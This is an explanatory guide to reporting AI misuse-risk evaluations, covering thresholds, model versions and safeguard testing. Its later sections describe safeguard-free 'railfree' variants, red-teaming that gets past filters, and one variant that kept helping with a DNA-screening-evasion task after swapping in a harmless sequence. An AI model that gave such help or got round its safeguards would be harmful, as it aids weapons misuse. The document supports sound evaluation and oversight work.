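# Reporting Standards for Evaluations of AI Misuse Risk

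## What a misuse evaluation is and what its report is for

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help a person cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. AI developers usually run these tests before they release a new model. They publish the results in a model report, which many of them call a system card or a model card. Regulators, researchers and customers depend on this report because the tests can involve private questions and unreleased versions of the model, which outsiders cannot obtain.

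To take an invented example, a model report might include the claim "the model scored 60% on a virology test." The reader can't tell from this whether the model tested was the one the company released or an earlier, perhaps weaker version, or whether it had protections that made it refuse some questions. The reader also doesn't learn what a virologist, a biology student or last year's model would have scored. The company may have found 60% alarming and tightened its protections, or found it harmless and gone ahead, and the reader can't tell which.

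The missing comparison alone makes the number impossible to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, uses the same figure to make this point, and its invented sample texts happen to show how much the figure's meaning can vary. In one sample, science undergraduates score 60%, so a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill. In another, specialists with doctorates average 62%, so a model at 60% would be close to their level. In a third, a panel of biosecurity experts treats any score from 45% to 65% as moderately concerning.

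### Threats, safeguards and three kinds of test

An evaluator starts from a threat model, which describes who might misuse a model, what harm they might intend, and which of the model's abilities would help them. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make a dangerous pathogen. Most such groups would fail at the laboratory technique. The evaluator therefore tests whether the model can give expert advice on technique that a novice could follow, which is why a virology test is relevant.

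Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering what users send and what the model returns. They complicate every misuse evaluation because a model that has the knowledge to answer but refuses gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge, even though a determined user may get around the refusal. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test models both with and without safeguards.

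Developers have also committed in advance to act on the results. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the twelve developers that had published safety policies by April 2026. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments, under which a developer must add stated protections or restrict access if a model's abilities cross a stated threshold. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. Because a score can trigger such a step, the report needs to explain clearly how the score was produced, which depends first on the kind of test.

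The most common kind of misuse evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators usually score automatically. Zhang's examples include LAB-Bench, which has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and a 322-question virology test that virologists with doctorates wrote to assess practical laboratory know-how. Benchmarks are good for comparing models because evaluators can give each model the same questions. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. This is strong evidence about how the two models compare but weaker evidence about what a person could do with either, because a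 benchmark leaves out the long back-and-forth in which a real user tries something, fails and asks again.

In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries. They question the model freely, follow up on promising answers and look for weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. Experts who worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 judged that it could speed up a researcher's work but could not produce truly new ideas. A multiple-choice score could not have supported that judgement. But the judgement depends on who the experts were, how much time they had and what resources they could use, and a second team might reach a different one.

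An uplift study comes closest to answering the question that a threat model raises. It compares people who have the AI model with people who have a stated alternative, and uplift is the difference in what the two groups can do. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices access to several leading models and a similar group only ordinary internet search. The first group was about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Answering questions about biology is different from doing the laboratory work, so this result needs careful interpretation. Researchers also cannot recruit terrorists or let volunteers grow a real weapon, so they study stand-ins and often use a harmless organism. The usefulness of the result depends on how well the stand-ins fit the threat and on exactly which quantity the study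 estimates (its estimand).

If a model fails an easy test after a serious effort to draw out its best performance, evaluators have good grounds to conclude that it lacks harder related skills too. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show only that a system is dangerous, not that it is safe. This claim is too strong for weak models but has more force for capable ones. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

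A high score on a misuse evaluation does not establish that an AI system raises real-world risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report still found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because producing weapons involves practical barriers that advice alone does not remove.

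### Who writes the reports and who reads them

Developers write most model reports, often using outside evaluators for particular tests. Government bodies also write them. In 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, assessed the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Different readers need different things from the report. A regulator needs to know whether a developer has met its legal duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Zhang notes that governments have so far mostly required openness about misuse risks and have seldom prescribed particular tests, so much depends on the quality of the report. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists want early warning so they can prepare defences before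 a dangerous ability becomes widespread. Businesses consult the report before buying, and members of the public mostly want to know whether they can believe the developer's assurance.

A developer reports on its own product, often on a tight commercial schedule, so its report can have gaps even when it does not intend to mislead. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI changed a public benchmark of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and more realistic. But readers could no longer compare the score with published results without knowing exactly what OpenAI had altered.

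### From model cards to STREAM

Other fields faced this problem earlier. In medicine, the CONSORT guidelines specify what a report of a randomised clinical trial must include, so that other doctors can judge the result. Medicine also shows the danger of selective evidence. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, while many patients faced a serious cardiovascular risk.

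In AI, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard format for reporting a model's basic details and test results. That same year NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist that asked authors to describe their models, data, code and procedures. Neither addressed the difficulties of reporting on dangerous capabilities, where an author must connect a score to a threat and may have good reason to keep some details secret. In 2024 Luca Righetti, of the research group GovAI, wrote a checklist for reports on tests of AI models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It became the starting point for STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, which appeared in August 2025.

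STREAM's three lead authors each expanded Righetti's checklist separately, drawing on faults they had seen in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They sought comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and the leading AI companies. Five people then applied a late draft to two real model reports, and the authors reworded criteria after their feedback. The companies' involvement made the criteria practical for people who write model reports under pressure, and the authors changed or dropped items that reviewers considered too sensitive to publish. But it also gave the companies a say in the standard by which others would judge them.

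The result has 28 criteria in six categories. Applied to the invented virology score, they would fill in the following:

| Category | Criteria | What a reader of "60% on a virology test" would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test bears on, what score would count as strong evidence, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, in what format, and who or what marked the answers |
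| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version took the test, with which safeguards active, and what the evaluators did to draw out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Whether 60% is an average or a best run, how uncertain it is, and how it changes under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | What human participants scored, or why there were none and what comparison replaces them |
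| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and how much time its staff had to reach it |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test requires all 28. Six apply only when people or another AI model mark written answers, and two apply only when there is no human baseline. Twenty apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

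This first version of the standard deliberately covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cyberattacks would be fairly easy. The required facts must appear in the model report itself. A developer that leaves human scores out of its report does not meet the criterion, even if the benchmark's designers published them elsewhere.

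STREAM measures only the reporting, which is its most easily misunderstood limit. A developer could satisfy every criterion by fully describing a poor test, though outsiders could then see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. They also designed it to serve as a scoring rubric, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to examine recent releases.

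### The safety institutes' guidance of 2026

Governments have approached the same problem from the outside evaluator's perspective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 its members published their points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, issued by UK AISI, the British institute that coordinates the network. They want evaluators to state their objectives before they begin, describe each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms that people without technical training can follow. These principles apply to evaluations on any subject, including cyberattacks. A report could meet every STREAM criterion and still not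 explain its main findings in such terms.

The members left open whether evaluators should work from "risk models", meaning theories of how the measured ability could lead to harm. STREAM requires a threat model. The two positions are closer than they look, because the people who hesitated were thinking of general capability tests, which aren't used to make claims about harm. Once a developer cites a score as evidence about misuse, readers need a theory of how the score relates to misuse.

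The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It builds on a draft that CAISI released for comment in January, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces. *Best Practice* covers the daily work of testing in more detail than STREAM does. For instance, it recommends that evaluators record which company served the model to them, because the same model can perform differently from one provider to another. It covers only automatically marked tests, not red-teaming, uplift studies or the interpretation of results.

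The fullest account of what evaluators should disclose is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of the network's companion posts, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute. (ISED is Canada's federal industry department.) Its default is to publish as much as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should give the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. STREAM's criteria cover only some aspects of conflicts of interest, such as a developer's role in creating the test. Evaluators who work for the developer, or who want its next contract, should tell the reader so.

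The Canadian institute would withhold three kinds of material: test questions with hazardous content, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of any benchmark to prevent later models from learning the answers in training. Evaluators still disagree about how much of a benchmark that is. Instead of publishing hazardous questions, an evaluator can explain how the authors wrote and checked them and provide harmless made-up samples. Trusted bodies such as government institutes may receive more than the public, and the developer may need the full details to fix a weakness.

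This means public readers have to trust the withheld information without seeing it. McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial remedy called an attestation, a statement by an independent party that it has seen and checked that information.

There is less guidance for reporting red-teaming and uplift studies. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice and refer researchers to CONSORT and other clinical research guidelines, while the network points to suggestions from the research organisation RAND. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools.

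## Stating the threat, the decision and the threshold before testing

The report should begin with a decision that someone faces, and the evaluators should write it down before they run any tests. The decision determines which facts matter, how precise they need to be and when they have to be ready. Without it, evaluators could spend months measuring what a model knows about virology and never reach a natural stopping point.

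Stating the threat, the decision and the threshold takes only a few sentences. In a hypothetical example, a developer's release committee must decide by 14 March whether to release a model to everyone with standard safeguards, release it with extra filters on biology questions, or offer it only to vetted laboratories. The committee will choose the first option only if the evaluators can show that the model doesn't give novices expert-level help with laboratory work.

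Each part of that statement affects the testing. The date excludes a laboratory study that would finish in June. The options matter because a developer that meant to publish the model's weights could not add filters afterwards, so the evaluators would have to test the model with its safeguards removed. McCaslin and colleagues note that such releases are often irreversible.

When a report names the people who decide, readers know who could have overruled the evaluators. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if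 their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

### Specifying the threat model

At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues want a threat model to specify the actor, the relevant AI capabilities and the route to harm (a known pathogen or a new one, for instance). For full credit, the report must also explain why the test is a good measure of those capabilities and what its limitations are. Their invented sample text includes one such limitation, which is that its troubleshooting test does not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

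The most useful detail is the step at which the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how to find that step for cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers first list the steps an attacker must complete, known as the kill chain, and then look for the bottlenecks that stop most attackers. Help with a step that attackers already find easy adds little risk, so evaluators should test whether the model helps with the bottlenecks.

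The bottleneck depends on the actor. The table compares STREAM's invented novice group with the expert team in Anthropic's policy.

| | Novice group (invented, from STREAM) | Expert team (from Anthropic's policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | At most an undergraduate science degree | Support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes |
| Resources | About $15,000 | Millions of dollars |
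| Harm | A known pathogen from the US government's list of the most dangerous agents | A new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more |
| Where the model would help | Specialised laboratory technique | Work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |

A test of laboratory troubleshooting, with students as the comparison, is sensible for the novices. It is almost no use for assessing the expert team, whose members can already troubleshoot. For that team, evaluators need long, open-ended design problems, with leading specialists to judge the answers and serve as the comparison. The experts' finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not produce truly new ideas is evidence about the threat from the expert team. It is little help in assessing the threat from novices, because a model with no new ideas might still be a very good laboratory tutor.

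A threat model also needs to specify what the actor would use if the AI model did not exist. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixing the date prevents a problem that McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting. If a developer compares each model only with the latest rival, every release seems to add little, even while the total help available to an attacker becomes alarming.

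### Rule-out and rule-in thresholds

A rule-out threshold is a score below which evaluators conclude that a dangerous capability is absent, and a rule-in threshold is a score above which they conclude that it is present. The two thresholds usually need different tests.

An easy test is useful for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that fails it probably lacks harder related skills too. Passing is only weak evidence that a model has the capability, because many models that can't do the dangerous task will also pass.

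Failing a test can change evaluators' beliefs about a model more than passing it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the evaluators initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass the test 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass half the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the evaluators' estimate from 30% to under 2%, while a pass raises it only to 46%.

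The calculation also shows why evaluators need to make a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance before ruling out a capability. A capable model might pass only 60% of the time if it sometimes refuses to answer or the evaluators prompt it badly. A fail would then leave their belief that the model is capable at 26%, close to where it started.

OpenAI likewise explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its duties under Californian and EU rules, that some of its own evaluations can help rule out a capability but can't establish one. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better prompts and scaffolds after release. A model that scores just below a rule-out threshold might therefore exceed it later. In one of STREAM's invented samples, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions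 but 63.7% with extra scaffolding, more computation and the best of five attempts. A rule-out threshold of 60% would clear the model only under the standard conditions, so evaluators have to set the test conditions along with the threshold.

For a rule-in threshold, developers need a test that a model would be very unlikely to pass without the dangerous capability. Such a test is easier to design in cybersecurity, where they can ask a model to break into an isolated copy of a well-defended system and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test with a biological weapon, so evidence of a biological capability is indirect, and developers usually have to combine several kinds.

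### From score to action

STREAM's sample text uses an invented rule-out threshold of 60%, set at the average score of its science undergraduates. The test consists of multiple-choice troubleshooting questions and is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of expert-level skill and calls for further testing. The fictional developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most misuse would not require.

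The sample ends with how to interpret the result. The table below adds actions for the release committee described earlier. Apart from STREAM's threshold, the table's contents are also invented.

| Result with safeguards removed | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60%, even allowing for statistical uncertainty | Strong evidence that the model lacks the skill | Release with standard safeguards |
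| Below 60%, but too close to be sure | The test has not ruled out the skill | Repeat the test; if the result is still unclear, act as for 60% or more |
| 60% or more | Some evidence of the skill | Release with biology filters and begin a study with novices |
| 60% or more, and the novices later improve by at least 30 percentage points | Strong evidence that the model helps novices | Restrict the model to vetted laboratories |
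| Any score, if the model refused more than 5% of questions | The score may understate the model's skill | Remove the remaining safeguards and repeat the test |

The third row commits the developer to act before it has proof. This has drawbacks, because the filters will block some legitimate biologists and the study may find nothing. The alternative is to treat a model as safe because it has not yet been shown to be dangerous, which an easy test can't justify. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it could not rule this out.

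### Pre-registration and falsification

Pre-registration means recording the analysis and its interpretation, in public or with a third party, before the results are known. It guards against the temptation to change the threshold after seeing the score. Suppose the invented model scores 63% a week before launch. Someone on the team remembers that 30% of the questions were barely relevant and suggests that 65% would have been a more sensible threshold. The suggestion might be right, but the team would probably not have looked for the flaw if the model had scored 57%. Readers cannot tell whether the team raised the threshold to correct the flaw or to suit the score.

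Social scientists and others adopted pre-registration after the replication crisis, when many published findings failed to hold up in repeat experiments. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state whether the developer pre-registered its interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. As the criterion is worded, a developer that truthfully answers "no" would seem to meet it, which fits a standard for grading only the reporting.

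A developer can still pre-register a self-serving threshold. If it has already tested an early version of the model, it has a good idea of what the final version will score and can set the threshold accordingly. The record should therefore list any relevant results the team had already seen, as well as the test, its conditions, the thresholds and the planned actions.

The report should also state what result would have changed its conclusion. If no plausible result could have led the developer to call the model dangerous, its finding that the model is safe carries no information. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate such a falsification condition with an invented developer that would move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five conditions held:

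1. The model scores above the average human expert on two or more chemical and biological benchmarks.
2. Access to the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
3. Red-teamers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
4. Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat for four or more scenarios.
5. More than half of an expert panel judges that safe release would require stronger protections.

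An outsider can easily check this rule by counting the conditions met, but it gives every condition the same weight. If novices improved by 70 points but the model met only one other condition, the developer would leave the risk tier unchanged, although the novices' improvement might be the most alarming result in the report. The first two conditions also measure ability while the third measures safeguards, so a capable model with strong filters could stay in the lower tier until somebody found a way around the filters. A developer could fix the rule by letting any one extreme result trigger the higher tier.

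Falsification conditions can also apply after a model's release. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Most of these choices should start from the capability thresholds that the large developers have already published and the safeguards they require. The table gives the 2026 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons at OpenAI and Anthropic.

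| Threshold | What the model could do | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Enable a person with a basic technical background to create a known threat | Withhold release unless safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological threat without human help | Apply the same test of remaining risk |
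| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve current protections, including misuse filters, access controls and security against theft |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |

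OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line between novices and experts in nearly the same place. They differ more on how they would determine that a model had crossed it. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for a first round of automated tests, then reaches an overall judgement that also draws on red-teaming and outside evaluations. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide the matter. That fairly describes the state of the science, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic's policy also has to last for many models, whereas a team that will test one model next month can still fix its thresholds for that round.

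They also differ in what they promise. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, but kept all its existing protections. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Readers who see one of its thresholds in a model report need to know which kind of response it triggers.

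Cybersecurity thresholds are less settled. The Frontier Model Forum found that most frameworks include some version of two thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out complete attacks by itself. Few consider what a highly skilled, well-funded group could do with a model, although such groups may be able to cause the most harm. The wording also varies widely. Meta asks whether a model can, without human help, break into a corporate-scale network with up-to-date protections, and an evaluator could build a test for that. Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm at a severe scale, so whoever applies it must decide how much uplift is sufficient. The Forum acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on what "significant" uplift means.

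OpenAI's handling of its Astra model illustrates the whole sequence. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at this level, whereas the lower "High" level restricts only deployment. OpenAI therefore slowed work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, having said it would limit the most advanced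 cyber features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI had published the same definition in May, as Tier 3 for cyber offence in its Frontier Governance Framework, so outsiders can verify that the threshold came before the result. To check how OpenAI interpreted "many" and "well-defended", they would also need it to report which systems it used and how often the model succeeded.

### RAND's if-then framework for biological tools

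A developer's framework binds only that developer and mostly concerns general-purpose models. Governments face a similar problem with AI-enabled biological tools, which are AI systems for work in the life sciences. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee (2026) and five co-authors at RAND propose an "if-then" framework for these tools. The framework identifies hazardous capabilities that the tools might acquire, sets a risk threshold for each capability, and links each threshold to a policy response. They argue that no existing mechanism ties protective measures to specific advances in these technologies, and that current rules can't keep up with new hazards in near real time.

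The logic is the same as in the developers' frameworks, but the decision-makers and their options are different. A company can delay a launch or add a filter. The RAND paper addresses public as well as private decision-makers, and its responses include steps policymakers can take to prepare before a capability arrives. This changes what a report on a biological tool should say at the outset, because a result that would help a company choose between two filters may be of little use to an official deciding whether to start preparing now.

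### When thresholds go stale

The main objection to fixing thresholds in advance is that they go out of date. Models improve until they pass every easy test, and then the tests can no longer rule anything out. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Threat models also change, because defenders adopt the same tools as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of cyber thresholds, published on 13 February 2026, dated quickly too. It included a threshold for Anthropic, which removed references to cyber operations from its policy eleven days later.

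This is a good argument against permanent thresholds, but pre-registration doesn't require them. A developer may revise a threshold if it discloses the change. Anthropic keeps a public log of its policy's versions, most with the changes marked, and has committed to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and said it did so to match the threat of concern more closely. Outsiders can compare the two wordings and disagree with the change.

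Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to make a convenient change. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have required very costly protections or even a pause. A company could also avoid these requirements by raising the threshold, so the timing of a revision matters. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while it was still assessing Astra. That was an awkward time to change the rules, although OpenAI later declared the Critical threshold crossed.

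A developer that revises a threshold after testing begins should publish the old and new versions, the model's result under each, and the date and reason for the change. Readers can then see whether the model passes one version and fails the other, which would mean the decision depended on the revision.

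## Identifying the model version and the safeguards tested

A score applies to one version of a model running with one set of safeguards, and a product name doesn't identify either. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT subscribers but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's model report distinguished the two versions by month of release. If an outside evaluator wrote only "we tested GPT-5.6 Sol in September," readers couldn't tell which version was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, reported on another update that kept both models' old names.

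An update can change the behaviour that a misuse evaluation measures. LatchBio, a San Francisco company that builds biology benchmarks for AI, tested several versions of xAI's Grok 4.6. The later version was much better than the earlier ones at refusing disguised dangerous tasks while still completing legitimate research. Anyone who relied on the earlier versions' results would have misjudged the later version's safeguards.

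Comparisons with older models have the same problem. In its report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI warned that its scores for earlier models came from the latest versions of those models and might differ from the scores it published when they launched. To judge how much a new model adds, a reader has to know which version of the old model it was compared with.

The same model version can also behave differently for different customers, because developers vary the safeguards. A vetted laboratory may get a model without the biology filters that apply to other customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal standard to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Two evaluators could therefore send the same question to the same weights on the same day and get different answers because of their accounts.

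### The fields to report

The table shows what a report should state about each version tested. The entries are for an invented model called Heron 3.

| Field | Invented entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier and date | Checkpoint 0412, saved on 12 April 2026 | To match the result with other tests of the same weights |
| Relation to the released version | Three weeks of training short of the version released on 20 May | To judge whether the result covers the product |
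| Expected capability difference | The released version scored 4 points higher on a similar biology benchmark | To adjust the score |
| Safeguards | Hazardous papers removed from training data; refusal training present; input and output filters off; account monitoring off | To interpret refusals and low scores |
| Access route | The developer's programming interface (API), through a research account exempt from filters | To compare the test with what ordinary users can reach |

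The capability difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose checkpoint 0412 scored 58% on a test with a rule-out threshold of 60%. The developer could say that the model had passed, but if the 4-point gain carried over to this test, the released version would score about 62%.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for an estimate of this difference whenever a developer tested other versions of a model but not the one it deployed. They acknowledge that there is no established method for this. They would accept a comparison on a benchmark where both versions could still score higher, an account of how the training differed, or a brief description in words. The description is the weakest option, because a reader can't tell from "slightly more capable" whether the released model would score above or below 60%.

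The date of a model version can be ambiguous if it is written only in numbers. STREAM's sample text dates the first version of its fictional model 1/11/2024, the second 15/12/2024 and the public release 1/20/2025. The second date puts the day first and the third puts the month first, so 1/11/2024 could mean 1 November or 11 January. Writing the month as a word avoids this ambiguity.

A report can describe the model versions once, but it must label every result with the version that produced it. Evaluators who received several versions should say which ones they left out. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, says it had access to multiple checkpoints. It presents results only for the one it understood to be representative of the launch model, and for a copy of that checkpoint without safeguards. Under its published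 principles, SecureBio also discloses which configurations it could use for each evaluation and says when its access was inadequate.

The safeguards field is the hardest to complete, because safeguards act at different points and evaluators can't switch all of them off. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups biological safeguards by function. One group, which it calls capability limitation, changes the training or the weights so that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, often by filtering the training data. An evaluator who wanted to test the model without that safeguard would need a different model. The report should therefore say that every version tested had this safeguard, and should not describe any of them as having no safeguards.

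Other safeguards are easier to separate. For cyber abuse, OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, filters around the model, and offline detection. Evaluators can turn off the filters without changing the weights, but removing trained refusals usually requires changing them. Offline detection probably won't alter a benchmark score, but it might get a real attacker's account closed, so a report that omits it understates the product's protection.

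### Testing with and without safeguards

A test with all the safeguards on measures what an ordinary user would get, including how often the safeguards block harmless work. Testing the model without safeguards approximates what somebody could get after defeating them. A developer that publishes only results with the safeguards on understates how dangerous its model would be if someone found a way past them.

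Turning the filters off is not enough for the second kind of test, because the model may still refuse the task. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI had disabled its biology filters, but the launch candidate still refused outright to do a task about evading DNA synthesis screening, which companies that make DNA to order use to catch requests for dangerous sequences. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" variant, which has no filters and doesn't show trained refusals (other evaluators call such models "helpful-only"). This variant set a new record on the same task, though the approach it found would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. Testing only the launch candidate would not have shown whether the model could do the task.

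Railfree models can also give misleadingly low scores. Developers typically make them by training the model further, which changes the weights that hold its knowledge and reasoning, so the model may lose some ability along with its refusals. McCaslin and colleagues point to one OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Two tests are weak evidence, and chance could explain some of the difference. Still, evaluators who want to rule out a capability shouldn't assume that the railfree score is the highest the model can reach.

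Evaluators can check for this damage by giving both versions harmless questions that are about as hard as the hazardous ones and that neither version should refuse. If the version without guardrails does worse on these, its score on the hazardous questions is probably too low. The report should give both results.

Comparisons between models also fail if the models are tested with different safeguards. In April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had turned off the filters for the GPT-5.5 test, while the figure for GPT-5.4 included the effect of its filters. SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once deployed.

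### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes tests of several variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. SecureBio's next major finding about safeguards came from an intermediate variant, which had its filters off but its trained refusals supposedly intact.

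SecureBio got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

The model's biological knowledge was high, but not much higher overall than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The first variant with filters off scored about 61% on the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It also improved modestly on a test about dangerous human pathogens but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge. These scores exclude questions the model refused.

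SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks that required many steps with tools. In one set, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The railfree variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across these tasks and exceeded the published baselines in some cases. On a harder version of the screening-evasion task, it scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant.

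The variants differed most in how often they refused that last task:

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology filters | Trained refusals | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variant with filters off | Off | Present, but rarely triggered | 2.1% |
| Updated variant with filters off | Off | Present | 100% |
| Railfree variant | Off | Removed | 0% |
| Three configurations with production safeguards | On | Present | 100%, through blocks outside the model |

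Earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this task even without filters, so the 2.1% result was surprising. In some cases the first variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky than direct help, but warned that the same help could apply to a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated variant, which refused every request.

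SecureBio found the problem only because it could switch off the filters and leave the other layer of protection in place. That other layer matters because somebody might get past the filters, or OpenAI might disable them for a trusted customer. Testing only the production configurations would not have revealed the problem, because their filters blocked everything throughout the assessment. Nor would testing the railfree variant, since it is supposed to comply.

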